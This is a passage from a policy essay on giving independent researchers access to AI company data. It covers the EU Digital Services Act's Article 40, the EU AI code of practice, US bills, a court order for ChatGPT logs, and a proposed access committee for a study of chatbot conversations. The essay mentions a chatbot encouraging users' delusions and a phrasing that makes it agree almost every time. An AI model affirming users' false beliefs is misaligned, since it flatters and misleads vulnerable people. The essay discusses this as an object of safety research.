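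The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is probably a better model than the Oversight Board. The US government and the motor industry fund it jointly, and independent committees evaluate the projects. Carmakers therefore help pay for research that they don't control and that may harm their interests.

The main weakness of an intermediary that relies on voluntary contracts is that a company can leave. Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to prevent this, although they work for evaluation organisations that could gain business from compulsory audits. A regulator could compel a company to take part, but it may be slow, and a new government could change its priorities or cut its budget. Users may also dislike having a government agency involved with their private chats. The EU has partly avoided that problem by letting regulators decide who gets data without handling it themselves.

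### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers apply for their non-public data. The full procedure has been in force since 29 October 2025:

1. A researcher at a university or other research organisation applies through an EU website. The project must help people understand "systemic risks", which include serious harm to mental well-being, or judge how well a platform reduces them.
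2. The researcher shows independence from commercial interests, discloses who is funding the work, explains how they will protect the data, and promises to publish the results free of charge. As Kalkar and colleagues note, they must also show that the access is necessary and proportionate.
3. The national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, makes the decision, normally within 80 working days. A researcher can apply through the regulator at home, which gives an opinion first.
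4. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
6. The regulator decides on the platform's request within another 15 days. The researcher then gets access on the terms it has set, which can include a secure environment.

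The company doesn't choose the researcher or the question, or decide its own objection, and bad publicity isn't a valid reason to object. Article 40 therefore removes most of the need for company permission that Wagner criticised. But the process is slow, since 80 working days is about 16 weeks, four times the deadline proposed earlier for an AI company's committee. Article 40 also excludes many safety non-profits.

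The early results came from a simpler part of Article 40, which covers data that anyone can see on a platform. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get this data. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Regulators had not yet reached their deadline for the first applications for non-public data, so the fine shows that the Commission will punish obstruction, but not that the new procedure works.

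No stand-alone chatbot was on the Commission's list of covered services at the start of 2026. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold, and the Commission was considering whether to add it. A chatbot built into a listed platform can fall under the law as part of that platform. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of the chatbot Grok.

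The example team should therefore check the current list before applying. Even if ChatGPT's search feature were on the list, OpenAI might argue that conversations without a web search fell outside the law. The team would also need a legal basis under the GDPR to read sensitive chats. Nobody knows whether a regulator would treat activations as data that a researcher can request.

### Other legal routes

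The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more useful for studying models. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, the models' written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who work in good faith, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

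Those publication terms are much better than the ones OpenAI gave METR in August. But each company still judges the applications itself, and Meta declined to sign the code. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a stronger power. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model for them.

American legislators have concentrated on catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028 by auditors financially independent of the developer. California's SB 813 creates an official status for verification organisations but doesn't require any company to use one. None of these measures would give the example team access to the logs it needs, because a chatbot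 that agrees with a user's delusion is not a catastrophic risk in the sense used in these measures.

A court has forced OpenAI to give outsiders far more conversations than any of these programmes involve. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case.

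That is 10,000 times as many conversations as the example team wants, and nobody asked the users. The publishers' lawyers and experts may use the logs only for the lawsuit, so safety researchers don't benefit directly. But if OpenAI can prepare 20 million conversations for its opponents in court, it can hardly claim that preparing 2,000 for a university would cost too much.

### An arrangement for the example study

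An AI company could set up an intermediary by contract without waiting for a law. The company would pay three years of the intermediary's costs into a trust in advance. Universities, a patients' group and a consumer group would nominate the trustees, who would appoint an access committee of seven: a statistician, a psychiatrist, a privacy lawyer, a security specialist, a researcher who studies model internals, and two users of the chatbot.

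Nobody could sit on the committee while they or a close relative held shares in an AI company, or within two years of working for one. The company could send someone to answer questions, but that person would leave before the vote. If the committee's seven members met every fortnight and each meeting took a member two days, including reading, they would work 7 × 26 × 2 = 364 days a year in total. At $1,000 a day, that would cost $364,000, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a single audit of the lightest grade. Support staff would be an additional cost.

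The company could object to an applicant only with evidence of a security risk or a conflict of interest. It would see each paper 20 working days before publication and could object on grounds of privacy, security or trade secrets. An arbitrator who had read the full text would rule on any objection, and the team would mark every cut in the published version and explain why it was made.

Suppose the example team finds that the chatbot encouraged a false belief in 240 of the 800 genuine cases. The company might raise four objections:

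| Company's objection | Arbitrator's decision |
|---|---|
| The paper names the layer that the probe reads, which could help rivals. | The team writes "a late layer" instead. The AUROC stays in. |
| The paper describes a way of phrasing a delusion that makes the chatbot agree almost every time. | The team leaves this part out for up to 90 days, then publishes it even if the company hasn't fixed the problem. |
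| Journalists will report that the chatbot encourages delusions in 30% of all chats. | The figure stays in. The team explains beside it how it selected the conversations, and the company may publish a reply. |
| The findings could help people who are suing the company. | The arbitrator rejects the objection. |

The contract would also require the company to support any study the committee had already approved until that study was finished. Otherwise the company could leave as soon as it saw a result it disliked. It could still decline to renew after three years, but it would have to do so publicly.

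The company would also keep control of what it records. If it began deleting chats after a week, the team might have too few long conversations to study. The committee shouldn't be able to forbid this, because deleting chats sooner protects users. But it could require six months' notice, which would give researchers time to finish their work and let outsiders ask why the company was making the change.
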